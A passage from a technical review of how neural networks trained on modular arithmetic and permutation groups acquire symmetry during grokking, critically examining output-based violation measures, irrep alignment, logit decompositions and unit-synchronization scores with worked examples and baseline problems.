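Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are two algorithms. They observe that the input to each first-layer neuron is approximately a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* with the same frequency. If the two waves in each neuron have the same phase, the inputs to all the neurons of that frequency depend on just two numbers, the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, and the possible values fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the inputs depend on four numbers and the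 possible values form a torus, the surface of a ring.

Researchers trained hundreds of networks with four architectures on addition modulo 59. Networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention both formed discs, with almost the same distribution of phases. Even a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues formed a disc, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variation. Only the networks that received the two embeddings side by side, with separate weights for each, formed a torus.

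Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock does not occur naturally. Their theorem gives little support for this, because it assumes that each neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, which already excludes a clock at that layer. The trained networks provide good evidence that attention does not add the angles before the neurons receive them, but the networks' outputs still differ. On Zhong and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, where a low value means that the correct answer's score depends strongly on a − b, the fixed-attention network had 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. So the two networks seem to begin the same way but differ in how much the later steps remove the dependence on a − b.

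*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general unification. It compares the networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number modulo 66, for example, from its remainders modulo 6 and modulo 11. Each remainder identifies a coset, and only one number is in both cosets. A prime modulus has no useful cosets, so the paper introduces "approximate cosets", runs of neighbouring numbers on the circle for one frequency. Each neuron is active on one approximate coset, and combining several frequencies leaves one answer.

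This description covers clocks, pizzas and simpler networks, and it resembles the coset circuits in S5. It fits so many cases partly because it is easy to satisfy. Any neuron that follows a single wave is positive on one stretch of the circle, so it is automatically active on an approximate coset. Once we know that the neurons are waves, the description adds little about how the network computes the sum. A more specific finding is that networks trained modulo 66 favoured frequencies with exact cosets, such as frequency 11, whose wave depends only on the input's remainder modulo 6.

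### How much the symmetry settles

The symmetry's predictions hold up best for the features. Chughtai and colleagues examined seven groups and two architectures, and in every combination the irreps the network used accounted for at least 94% of the embeddings on average. For addition, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement "a robust empirical regularity". But only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers passed their test for circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% did with two to four layers. The test was strict, requiring each of the embedding's four leading directions to follow a single wave almost perfectly, so an embedding that blended a few frequencies would fail. Still, some of the embeddings that failed formed lines or other curves that nobody has fully analysed.

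The symmetry of arithmetic modulo a prime implies that chance determines which frequencies a network learns. Renaming the numbers can turn any nonzero frequency into any other, and the random choice of starting weights and training split doesn't depend on the naming. So every nonzero frequency must come up equally often over many runs, and the starting weights and split determine which ones appear in a particular run. In S5, no renaming turns one irrep into another, so networks could learn some irreps more often than others. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists the selection of irreps as an open problem and notes that researchers discover the outcome only "after the fact".

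The number of frequencies is more predictable. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and plain one-hot inputs use all the available frequencies, but that adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces them to a handful, for reasons they don't know. In the networks with few frequencies, the number grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. They also prove that about this many are enough for a reasonable margin between the correct answer and the others. By their formula, for addition modulo 113, six randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 95% chance of putting the correct answer ahead by more than 0.6, on the scale where each frequency contributes 1.

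The symmetry constrains the procedure least, because every procedure that gets the whole table right has symmetric answers. Requiring symmetric scores as well would rule out the pizza for addition, but for S5 it would still allow both the trace and the method with labelled places. Training doesn't reliably produce symmetric scores either. Wu and colleagues' S5 networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights when their place labels differed between neurons. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks got stuck in a poor solution, which would mean that training on S5 tends towards symmetric scores but doesn't always reach them.

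## Tracking symmetry in a network's outputs

Reverse-engineering a trained network can't show whether it became symmetric before, during or after generalisation. To test the claim about timing, we need a measure of symmetry we can compute throughout training. The most direct one compares the network's predictions on inputs related by a symmetry. We can compute it for any architecture without access to the weights, but a network can get a good score without having learned the task.

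### Comparing two predictions

We can convert a network's logits into a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. A commutative network gives the same list for (a, b) as for (b, a). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a list P is from a list Q:

KL(P, Q) = Σ_c P(c) × ln(P(c) / Q(c))

The sum runs over all answers c, and the result is in nats. Swapping P and Q usually changes it, so Hwang and Park average the two directions to get the symmetric KL divergence.

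Suppose there are three possible answers, and the network gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for one input pair and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for its mirror image.

- From the first list to the second: 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2301 − 0.1386 = 0.0915
- From the second to the first: 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.1726 + 0.2773 = 0.1047

The average is about 0.098 nats. The disagreement is mild because the first answer is the most likely one both times. The violation is much larger when the two outputs contradict each other. In addition modulo 113, if the network puts 99% on one answer for the first pair and 99% on a different answer for the second, and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other answers each time, the violation is 9.2 nats.

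A coarser measure checks only whether the top answers agree. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (Tan and Huang, 2023) used this "abelian test" on addition modulo 113 and also measured the distance between the two lists of logits. In a network trained with random noise added to its inputs, once the top answers agreed everywhere, they continued to agree, but the distance between the logits kept fluctuating.

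### Identities that involve several predictions

Associativity is harder to measure because (x + y) + z contains an inner sum. Hwang and Park compare predictions along "algebraically equivalent computation paths", but they don't specify whether they use the correct inner sums or the network's own answers.

If we supply the correct sums, comparing the predictions for (x + y, z) and (x, y + z) tests invariance under (a, b) → (a + k, b − k) instead of associativity, as noted earlier. Over all triples, this compares every two different pairs with the same total exactly twice, once in each order. The test also uses the correct answers to held-out questions, so it isn't independent of the test set.

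If we use the network's own answers for the inner sums, we test whether its table is consistent with itself. This test doesn't require the correct answers, but each comparison depends on four predictions, and a mistake in an inner sum gives the next prediction the wrong input. With 30% of the table in training, only 0.8% of triples rely entirely on training examples. The test can also disagree completely with the version that uses correct inner sums. A network that always returns its first input is perfectly associative by its own answers, because both groupings return x. With correct inner sums it fails, because one grouping returns x + y and the other returns x.

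Hwang and Park must have used the correct inner sums for the squared sum, (x + y)², because the network never outputs x + y. If they treated all six modular operations the same way, their associativity measure is an invariance measure for all six.

In the graph task, the network predicts a probability for each possible distance. Hwang and Park pick three points a, b and c such that b lies on a shortest route from a to c. They combine the predictions for the two legs by convolution, which gives the distribution of the total if the two distances are independent. For example, if the network gives each leg a 90% chance of being 1 and a 10% chance of being 2, the total is 2 with probability 81%, 3 with 18% and 4 with 1%. The violation is the divergence between this distribution and the network's direct prediction for a and c. Hwang and Park call the divergence symmetric, but their formula computes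 it in only one direction.

For comparisons, the measure uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of one of two answers. It assumes each person has a hidden score and the log-odds for two people equal the difference between their scores. The log-odds for a and b plus the log-odds for b and c should then equal the log-odds for a and c.

This is stricter than transitivity. Suppose a network is 90% sure of each of three correct answers: Ann is younger than Bea, Bea is younger than Cal, and Ann is younger than Cal. The answers are consistent, but the first two have log-odds of 2.20 each, which add up to 4.39, or a probability of 98.8%. The network should have been that confident in the third answer, so the violation is 0.096 nats. The measure partly tracks how confidence grows with distance, which the task's rule doesn't specify.

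### Three stages in fourteen tasks

Hwang and Park applied these measures to one-layer transformers with the same dimensions as the one in the opening run. They trained each for up to 100,000 epochs.

| Tasks | Share shown in training | Weight decay | Rule tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six operations modulo 113 | 30% | 1 | Commutativity and associativity, or substitutes |
| Distances on six graphs with 49 to 343 points | 80% | 3 | Triangle equality |
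| Comparing people by two or three attributes | 20% | 1 | Transitivity |

They describe the same three stages in all of these tasks. In the first, memorisation, the network fits its training examples. In the second, symmetry acquisition, the violation falls and test accuracy rises to 100%. In the third, geometric organisation, weight decay compresses the embeddings into fewer dimensions, and shapes such as circles and grids become visible. In their summary for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Hwang and Park write that generalisation occurs "before these geometric structures are fully formed". The timing and sharpness of the transitions vary between tasks, and the last two stages can overlap.

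To turn this into a criterion, they trained 20 networks per task from different random starting points and plotted each run's violation against the epoch. They report a "soft threshold", meaning that only runs whose violation drops below a certain level reliably reach perfect test accuracy. The level differs between tasks, and the boundary isn't perfectly sharp.

### Does the threshold forecast generalisation?

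Hwang and Park present the criterion as a diagnostic that anticipates generalisation. Whether their plots support this depends on how they coloured the points. In the main text, the colour indicates whether the run *ultimately* reaches perfect test accuracy, but in the appendix it indicates whether the run has done so *by that epoch*.

A run might memorise its examples by epoch 500 and generalise at epoch 10,000, with its violation still high at epoch 1,000. The main text's rule counts the point at epoch 1,000 as solved, so solved points must appear both above and below the threshold. The threshold could still be predictive if runs that fall below it go on to succeed. The appendix's rule counts the same point as unsolved. A clean separation under this rule means only that networks have low violations when their accuracy is perfect, so the violation need not fall before the network generalises.

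The main text reports that the measure separates solved from unsolved "checkpoints", which fits the appendix's rule better. It also describes the unsolved runs as ones that "yet" fail to generalise, which could fit either rule. Defining "solved" as 100% test accuracy is also a problem. A network at 95% counts as unsolved, so a threshold that it crosses at that point would predict only the last few percentage points.

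Showing that the threshold forecasts generalisation would require choosing it using some runs and applying it to new ones. For each new run, the lead time is the gap between when the violation crosses the threshold and when test accuracy first rises above chance. It would also be necessary to count the runs that cross the threshold and never generalise. Hwang and Park don't report lead times.

*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) measured lead times for three other quantities, which were existing progress measures adapted to the task of deciding whether two numbers have the same parity. The best of them started to improve only about 50 epochs before the test loss did. That warning is very short compared with the delay in the paper's example run, where the network had fitted its training data by epoch 375 but reached 95% test accuracy around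 epoch 9,600.

There are earlier signs. Lin and Wang briefly raised or lowered weight decay at different points in the same run. From about epoch 5,000, stronger weight decay consistently brought generalisation forward, although test accuracy was still at chance. Detecting this took 3,310 additional training branches, so it isn't a practical warning signal. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tracked how much the result of two successive weight updates depends on their order, which is unrelated to commutativity in the task. This quantity rose well before generalisation in two language-like tasks, and the lead time grew slightly faster than the time to grokking. In one task, a run that took ten times as long to grok had about fifteen times the lead time. A symmetry measure would have to be compared with signals like these before anyone could call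 it a good predictor.

### How much follows from logic

Low violation and high accuracy must go together to some extent, because a network that gives the right answer to every input with near certainty must have a violation close to zero.

For addition, the reverse is also true once the network has fitted its training examples. Suppose a held-out pair has the same sum as a training pair, and the network gives the training pair's correct answer a probability of 99%. If the network gets the held-out pair wrong, it gives the correct answer a probability of at most 50%. The violation between the two pairs is then at least ½ × (0.99 − 0.5) × ln 99, or about 1.1 nats. Every sum has training examples, so if the violation is below 1.1 nats for all pairs with the same sum, test accuracy must be 100%. If Hwang and Park supplied the correct inner sums, we should therefore expect a threshold in the largest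 violation, whatever causes the network to generalise.

A similar explanation applies to Tan and Huang's surprising finding that a network with ordinary training did not obey commutativity on its training data until it grokked. If the network has fitted (a, b) and the mirror image (b, a) is held out, its two answers agree only if it gets (b, a) right. With 30% of the table in training, the share of training pairs that pass the abelian test is roughly 30% plus 70% of the accuracy on their held-out mirror images, so it has to rise with test accuracy.

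The network that Tan and Huang trained with noisy inputs is more informative. It passed the abelian test right after fitting its training data and generalised fully later. To pass, it had to answer the held-out mirror images correctly, and these make up just under 30% of the test set. Tan and Huang describe its learning curve as "staircase-like", which would fit a first step at about 30% test accuracy. This suggests that a network can learn commutativity before it learns most of the task.

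To separate symmetry from accuracy, we should measure the violation only on tuples whose input pairs are all held out. Two held-out answers can agree without being right, so their agreement is not the same as test accuracy. In the opening run's split, about 9% of mirror-image couples lie entirely in the training set, 42% have one member in it and 49% are entirely held out. The percentages are the same for couples of pairs with equal sums. If the violation on the held-out couples falls while their answers are still mostly wrong, the network has learned the symmetry before the solution.

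The number of such couples depends on the split. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) calculates coverage, the share of symmetry orbits (sets of inputs linked by a symmetry) with at least one member in the training set. On addition modulo 97, a network trained on 40% of the table (coverage 0.637) did not grok completely, while one trained on 45% (coverage 0.695) did. These figures match orbits that each consist of a pair and its mirror image, since a random 40% of the table leaves out both members about 36% of the time. If each orbit instead contained all pairs with the same sum, both training sets would almost certainly include a member of every orbit, and coverage could not distinguish the two runs.

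Another problem is that different networks can have the same average violation. An average of 0.098 nats could mean that all related predictions differ as mildly as in the three-answer example, with no effect on any top answer. It could also come from a network that is 99% sure of every answer and wrong on about 70 of the 12,769 pairs. That network would count as unsolved because of a few outright contradictions among more than a million near-perfect comparisons.

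This is a good reason to also look at the largest violation, as Hwang and Park do in their appendix. But the largest violation depends on how many tuples one samples, and for addition it shows little more than whether the network has made any mistake. The share of related inputs with different top answers is a useful third measure, because neither one extreme case nor small differences in confidence can dominate it.

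### Networks that violate nothing

A network that always gives the same answer violates neither commutativity nor associativity. An untrained network comes close to this because it gives nearly the same probabilities for every input. Its violation of these symmetries should therefore start low, rise as it memorises its training examples and becomes confident in its answers, and fall again when it generalises. This means any threshold on the violation can only apply after memorisation.

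The next table gives approximate violations in nats for five imaginary networks on addition modulo 113, with 30% of the addition table in the training set. The untrained network's logits vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1. The last three networks assign 99% probability to their top answer. Under the wrong identity, (a, b) and (a + 1, b + 1) have the same answer.

| Network | Swapped pairs | Pairs with the same sum | Wrong identity | Test accuracy |
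|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Untrained | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Has memorised, guesses elsewhere | 8.3 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 1% |
| Also applies commutativity | 0 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 30% |
| Adds correctly | 0 | 0 | 9.2 | 100% |

Only the wrong identity distinguishes the first network from the last, because a network that adds correctly must violate it. If violations of the true and wrong identities decrease together during training, the network is becoming less sensitive to its inputs rather than more symmetric. Even with this control, a network that computed x + y + 5 would have the same three violations as one that adds correctly.

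The identity that Hwang and Park print as a substitute for associativity in x + xy + y is also wrong. If they had measured violation with it, a correct and confident network would have scored about 9 nats. But they report that low violation goes with generalisation in this task too, so the mistake is probably only in the printed table.

Untrained networks show how much of the score comes from the architecture. A transformer that ignores the order of its inputs is commutative before training, so a low violation after training doesn't show that it learned the symmetry. The baseline also differs between measures. A network that gives every output equal probability satisfies commutativity but violates the triangle equality, because the sum of two uniformly distributed distances peaks in the middle, like the total of two dice. The same violation in nats can therefore mean different things in different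 tasks.

This problem also arises in practice. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) compared four networks that process sets of points, using an established measure of rotation symmetry in which lower is better. An untrained network had the best score, 0.25. A network trained with rotated examples scored 0.37, and one trained without them scored 0.64. A network with exact rotation symmetry built in had the worst score, 1.00.

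There were two causes. The untrained network's output barely changed with its input, and the measure divides by the size of the output without checking whether the output varies. For the exactly symmetric network, the measure was based on the wrong rule for how the output should change.

Schlesinger and colleagues also compute their measures on randomly matched inputs as a chance baseline. We can do the same for operation tables by dividing the violation on related pairs by the violation on random pairs. For the untrained network in the table above, both are about 0.01, so the ratio is 1 and there is no sign of symmetry. For the network that adds correctly, the ratio is 0. For the constant network, both violations are 0, so the ratio is undefined, which makes the problem obvious.

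### Symmetry that holds only on familiar inputs

Researchers have studied similar questions in image networks for longer. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi et al., 2022) measures how quickly a network's output changes when an image is shifted or rotated very slightly, not counting any change the symmetry requires. This rate is called the Lie derivative, and it is zero for a perfectly symmetric network. Across 410 image classifiers, more accurate networks tended to be more symmetric. At the same accuracy, convolutional networks, which are designed around shifts, were no more symmetric than transformers.

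But the networks were less symmetric on test images than on training images, and the gap was larger on unfamiliar images, such as medical ones. Convolutional networks and transformers had gaps of similar size. Violations measured on the training set therefore understated the violations on new images, even for networks that generalise well.

The Lie derivative requires us to name the symmetry in advance. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022), in *LieGG*, instead recover it from the network:

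1. For each image in a dataset, calculate how the output would change under four basic distortions of the plane, which can be combined into rotations, stretches and shears.
2. Put the results for each image in one row of a matrix.
3. Find the combinations of distortions that this matrix sends almost to zero. These are the changes that the network ignores.

On images of rotated digits, the method recovered rotation, but the networks weren't fully invariant to it. A shallow network had learned a mixture of rotation, scaling and shearing. The degree to which networks violated invariance correlated with accuracy at −0.49, and some networks with equal accuracy had learned different symmetries. The method can't be applied directly to operation tables, because it relies on arbitrarily small changes, which one-hot symbols don't allow. It also detects only invariances, and Schlesinger and colleagues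 found that it misses the symmetry of a network whose output rotates along with its input.

In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, the same group (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) tested how well learned symmetry survives a change of data. They trained one network on rotated digits and built rotation invariance into another. The two were almost equally accurate, at 94.0% and 94.6%, but the parts of the image that most affected the first network's decision changed with the rotation. It scored only 0.17 on a similarity scale where the built-in network scored 1.00. Its invariance also deteriorated quickly as the researchers blended the digits with pictures of clothing, even when the change was slight. A third network, which they penalised for violating invariance during training, stayed invariant, but its accuracy was only 87.9% and it had become less sensitive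 to *every* change in its input, which brought it closer to the constant predictor.

*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) similarly warns that networks without built-in symmetry may look accurate on familiar data and still fail on transformed inputs. With an operation table, we can't test on unfamiliar symbols, because a symbol that never occurs in training has an untrained embedding. The held-out pairs are the nearest equivalent, and there are few enough of them that we can check every related tuple instead of a sample.

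## Tracking symmetry in weights and activations

A measure based on outputs detects a symmetry only once it affects the network's predictions. During the delay before the network generalises, the weights could already contain part of a general solution that changes few answers because memorised scores still outweigh it. Researchers therefore also measure how much of the embeddings, logits and hidden activations belongs to the task's irreps. These measures can detect structure earlier, but their values depend heavily on the baseline and on which irreps the researchers look for.

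### How much of the embedding lies in the target subspace

Jeong and colleagues compute the alignment of a network's embeddings in three steps:

1. Choose a target subspace and compute its projector P from the operation table.
2. Multiply both embedding matrices by P, which keeps only the part inside the subspace.
3. Add up the squares of all the remaining entries, and divide by the same sum for the original matrices.

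The row from the earlier example modulo 6 has 93% of its squared norm in frequency 1, so its alignment with that frequency is 0.93. A random row's alignment would average 2/6, or 0.33, because frequency 1 occupies two of the six dimensions. The standard irrep of S5 occupies 16 of 120 dimensions, so the average alignment with it before training is 0.133.

Alignment is only informative for a small subspace. All the irreps of S5 together form a faithful set, so by Jeong and colleagues' definition the whole input space is also a target subspace, and every network has an alignment of 1 with it. But alignment with the smallest target subspace can understate how well organised a network is. If a network for addition modulo 113 spreads its embeddings evenly over five frequencies, its alignment with any one of them is just 0.2.

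Nanda and colleagues avoided choosing frequencies by tracking the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally the norm is spread across all frequencies. Its curve had a very similar shape in all five of their runs, although the runs ended up with different frequencies.

Jeong and colleagues measured alignment with the standard irrep in their twenty ordinary S5 runs. The median was 0.545 and still rising at the first measurement after each run generalised, and it reached 0.905 by the end of training. Twelve runs finished above 0.85. The other eight stayed below 0.6 but still generalised fully. The two runs with the lowest alignment, both at about 0.33, were also the slowest to generalise, at steps 139,800 and 160,500.

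Jeong and colleagues conclude that a run generalises once it is close enough to the target subspace, before reaching it. If all runs share one critical level of alignment, it can't be higher than 0.33, because some networks solve the task at that level. We also can't tell from alignment whether the rest of the norm is in other useful irreps or is left over from memorisation.

The gap between 0.545 and 0.905 also shows that a single measurement at the moment of generalisation can be misleading. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found the same problem with effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which an embedding spreads its norm. In small feed-forward networks trained on modular arithmetic, effective rank at generalisation was three to five times its final value. Two of Truong's settings had effective ranks of about 46 and 48 at that point. With further training,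 the first fell only to about 42 and never fully generalised, while the second fell to about 12.

The timing also depended on the architecture. When Truong changed a transformer only by adding LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales activations, the share of the compression complete by the time of generalisation fell from 0.87 to 0.25. So an architectural detail unrelated to the task's symmetry can affect whether the embeddings seem to become simpler along with generalisation or long after it.

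### Splitting the logits by irrep

The embeddings don't reveal what the later layers do with the irreps. Jeong and colleagues therefore also split the logits into one part per irrep and a remainder. For S5 this works as follows:

1. For each input pair (a, b), subtract the average of its 120 logits. This leaves the network's probabilities unchanged.
2. For each irrep, calculate the character of c⁻¹ab for every input pair and every candidate answer c. This is the score that a network would give if it used only that irrep and the trace.
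3. Find the weight for each irrep that brings the weighted sum of these scores as close as possible to the real logits.
4. Whatever the weighted sum doesn't explain is the remainder.

The characters of different irreps are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, so each weight is the average of the logit times the character. An irrep's share is its squared weight divided by the sum of all the squared weights. For example, if the only nonzero weights are 5 for the sign irrep and 1 for the standard irrep, their shares are 25/26 and 1/26, or about 0.96 and 0.04.

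Jeong and colleagues call the weighted sum the generalising component and the remainder the memorising component. They chose the second name because, early in training, the remainder's top answer is correct for about as many pairs as the network has memorised. But a large remainder doesn't prove memorisation. The S5 circuit with five labelled places, described in the section on trained networks, answers every pair correctly and stores no examples. Yet with the labels −2 to 2, the characters account for only 53% of the variation in its scores, which puts the other 47% in the "memorising" component. That remainder never ranks the correct answer first, so its accuracy is better evidence of memorisation than its size. In the finished S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, about 15% of the variation was outside the characters, and deleting it did no harm.

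The next table combines the two measures for Jeong and colleagues' twenty runs.

| Step | Median over the twenty runs |
|---|---|
| 390 | Training examples fitted |
| 10,000 | Sign irrep has a share of 0.96 |
| 45,000 | Remainder alone is right for 1.9% of all pairs; test accuracy is 2.5% |
| 64,050 | Test accuracy reaches 95%; alignment is 0.545 at each run's own generalisation |
| End of training | Alignment is 0.905 |

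For much of the delay, nearly all of the generalising component belonged to the sign irrep, which encodes only whether a permutation is even or odd and can't raise accuracy above 1/60 by itself. The standard irrep's share rose about 60-fold from its low point in mid-delay to generalisation, and overtook the sign irrep's only at the end of the delay.

The sign irrep's early lead fits the theories of training, in which networks learn lower-dimensional irreps first and from less data. Marchetti and colleagues saw the same order in networks that learned the six symmetries of a triangle, and the gap between the two irreps grew as they lengthened the input sequence from two to five. In Chughtai and colleagues' S5 run, the sign irrep appeared around epoch 250 and the standard irrep around epoch 50,000.

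These runs show why a network can acquire the symmetry without acquiring the solution. A network that scored answers using only the sign irrep would have the full two-sided symmetry, because c⁻¹ab keeps its parity when (a, b) becomes (ga, bh) and c becomes gch. It would still get at least 59 out of 60 answers wrong, because the sign irrep isn't faithful.

The generalising component as a whole can also still solve the task when the share is 0.96. With the weights 5 and 1 from the example above, the correct answer scores 5 + 4 = 9, while the best wrong answer has the same parity and scores 5 + 1 = 6. Even a small positive weight on the standard irrep ranks the correct answer first if nothing else interferes, but in a real network the remainder does interfere. By step 45,000, median test accuracy was 2.5%, already above the 2.1% that parity alone could achieve on the held-out pairs, so something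 besides the sign irrep was contributing.

At step 45,000, the remainder's accuracy was far below 40%, the share of pairs in the training set. If the network still answered its training examples correctly, it must have combined the two components, for example by using parity to rule out half of the candidates and the remainder to choose among the rest.

Running each part alone is a more direct test. Chughtai and colleagues tracked two losses during training. The restricted loss measures how well the network does with only the irreps it uses at the end of training, and the excluded loss measures how well it does on the training examples without those irreps. On S5, the restricted loss started to fall before test accuracy rose. But they identified those irreps in the finished network, so someone watching a new run would have to track every candidate irrep.

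### Counting hidden units that agree

Sivasankar (2026), in *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, proposed a measure that needs no knowledge of the final irreps. It checks how many hidden units have the same strongest irrep. For multiplication modulo 113, which has the structure of addition modulo 112, the calculation is:

1. For each hidden unit, average its activity over all input pairs with the same answer. This gives a profile with one number per nonzero answer.
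2. Arrange the answers by their discrete logarithm and split the profile into its 56 frequencies.
3. Record which frequency is strongest in each unit.
4. Find the most common one. Suppose 300 of the 512 units share it, which is 58.6%.
5. Correct for the 1/56, or 1.8%, that an even spread would give: (0.586 − 0.018)/(1 − 0.018) ≈ 0.58.

The score is 0 if the units are spread evenly across frequencies and 1 if they all share the same one. For noncommutative groups, irreps replace the frequencies, but the measure excludes one-dimensional irreps. On S5, it therefore excludes the sign irrep, which dominated the logits for much of the delay in Jeong and colleagues' runs.

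A network can be organised and still have a low score. He et al. proved that in their setting, where the group is commutative, the units spread evenly over the irreps. If each of 512 units settled on a single frequency, picked at random from 56, the most common frequency would have about 17 units and the score would be about 0.02. A network with its units divided equally among five frequencies would score 0.19. Both scores are below 0.50, Sivasankar's threshold for calling the units synchronised.

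Counting the irreps a network uses doesn't work well either. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, trained networks with 8 to 128 hidden units on modular addition with eight different moduli. For addition modulo 47, the number of frequencies explained 90% of the variation in test loss. But when they pooled all the moduli, it explained only 59%, while the number of hidden units explained 92%. Networks with about 20 frequencies differed in loss by up to a factor of 2,500. A model in which each unit is assigned a frequency at random accounted for 91% of the variation in the number of frequencies. So the count mostly reflected the size of the network, which wasn't apparent from comparing networks for a single modulus. However, units with a single irrep appeared only in networks that had solved the task.

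### Reading the same activations in three orders

A frequency is defined only once the answers are put in some order. The following example for multiplication modulo 7 shows how the wrong order can hide the fact that two units have the same frequency. The discrete-log order lists the answers as successive powers of 3 modulo 7, which are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. In that order, both units in the table follow a wave of frequency 1, with phases a quarter of a cycle apart.

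| | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete-log order: 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 | 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.87, 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87 |
| Strongest frequency | 1, with 100% of the squared norm | 1, with 100% |
| Natural order: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0, 0.87, 0.87, −0.87, −0.87, 0 |
| Strongest frequency | 3, with 89% | 1, with 75% |

The activity is the same in both orders, but only the discrete-log order shows that the units agree.

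Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, had already seen a similar effect in weights. They multiplied the first-layer weights for a by those for b and summed over all hidden units, which gives a grid with one number per input pair. In networks trained on addition or subtraction modulo 61, the grid had stripes because its numbers depended almost only on a + b or a − b. For multiplication and division, the stripes appeared only after reordering the grid by the discrete logarithm. Their "circulant deviation" measures how much the numbers vary along each stripe. It fell for five to ten epochs while test accuracy was still low. Like the output measures, it has a trivial solution, since a grid of identical numbers also has zero deviation.

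Sivasankar later revised the paper, retitled it *Learned structure shows up earlier in the task's own basis*, and used the choice of order as a controlled experiment. The networks were two-layer transformers trained on 30% of the multiplication table modulo 59, 97 or 113, with 20 networks for each modulus. Sivasankar computed each unit's profile once and read it in discrete-log, natural and random order. The three readings share the same activations, training run and time of generalisation, so comparing them avoids a problem with comparing a signal to generalisation.

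The score in discrete-log order reached 0.50 before the other two scores in all 60 networks. When Sivasankar required a score to stay above the threshold for 500 steps, discrete-log order still came first in 59.

This result is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, in untrained networks modulo 97, 95% of the scores were below 0.24 in discrete-log order but below 0.05 in natural order, so scores in natural order had further to rise. Second, a layer whose units all share one frequency scores only about 0.35 to 0.40 in a wrong order, and would reach the fixed threshold of 0.50 only if its units also had similar phases. This almost guarantees that the wrong orders reach the threshold later.

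Sivasankar therefore gave each order its own threshold, set at the same distance above its untrained level. For rises from 0.10 to 0.35, the discrete-log order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for every modulus. The small rises are the best evidence because a wrong order can easily reach them too. With a rise of 0.10, and counting a single crossing of the threshold as enough, discrete-log order beat natural order by 16 to 4, 19 to 0 and 16 to 2 for the three moduli. The effect is real, but the fixed threshold exaggerated its size.

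### When the control is not wrong

Sivasankar repeated the comparison with 20 networks for each of six groups: S5, D16 (the 32 symmetries of a regular 16-sided polygon) and four groups of number pairs, such as Z5 × Z5, where pairs are added component by component modulo 5. This time, the comparison used the irreps instead of the discrete-log order. As controls, Sivasankar treated the elements as a single cycle, either in random order or in the dataset's order.

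The irreps came before the random orders with the fixed threshold in all, or all but one, of the networks that generalised in each group. The equal-rise check consisted of ten comparisons per group, using five rises, each with a single crossing and with a crossing that lasted 500 steps.

| Group | Comparisons in which the irreps came significantly earlier than random orders | Score of a perfectly organised layer in dataset order |
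|---|---|---|
| S5 | 10 of 10 | 0.07–0.29 |
| D16 | 0 of 10 | 0.61–0.67 |
| Z4 × Z5 | 10 of 10 | 0.45–1.00 |
| Z5 × Z5 | 7 of 10 | 1.00 |
| Z8 × Z9 | 10 of 10 | 0.49–1.00 |
| Z8 × Z8 | 10 of 10 | 0.48–1.00 |

D16 is the exception, partly because the measure leaves out one-dimensional irreps. When the D16 units synchronised, these irreps accounted for 49% of the strength of their profiles, compared with 10% on S5. Including them moved the result in the expected direction, but not significantly.

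The last column shows that the dataset order is a useful control only for S5. The dataset lists the pairs (a, b) of Z5 × Z5 as the numbers 5a + b, from 0 to 24. A wave in b then repeats every five entries, so it is also a pure wave in the dataset order, which was supposed to be the wrong one. Anyone using such a control should first use it to score an artificial, perfectly organised layer. If that layer gets a high score, the control can't show that the choice of irreps matters.

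A coding detail can cause an error of similar size. In a commutative group, the two complex irreps that make up a real wave are equally strong. If the program ranks them separately, rounding errors determine which one ranks first in each unit. Sivasankar built an artificial layer on Z8 × Z9 in which every unit had the same frequency. The layer scored 0.52 with separate ranking and 1.00 after each pair was merged. Among the 20 trained networks for this group, merging raised the number that synchronised before generalising from 6 to 17, but only 10 did so when the score had to stay above the threshold.

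Baselines should come from untrained networks instead of random noise. On S5, the 95th percentile of scores was 0.08 for noise profiles but 0.40 for untrained networks. Sivasankar suspects that averaging over answers creates some agreement by itself, because it acts separately on each irrep. The original version used a permutation test that shuffled the strongest frequencies among the units. If 300 of 512 units share a frequency, 300 still share it after any shuffle, so the test could never detect anything.

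### Measures that need no irreps

One can try to avoid choosing irreps. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) uses persistent homology, a method that finds loops in a cloud of points, to detect circular structure in what the network has learned. The method doesn't depend on how we order the numbers, so it would detect a loop equally well if the numbers were in a scrambled order around it. Detecting a circle therefore doesn't show that the circle is useful for addition.

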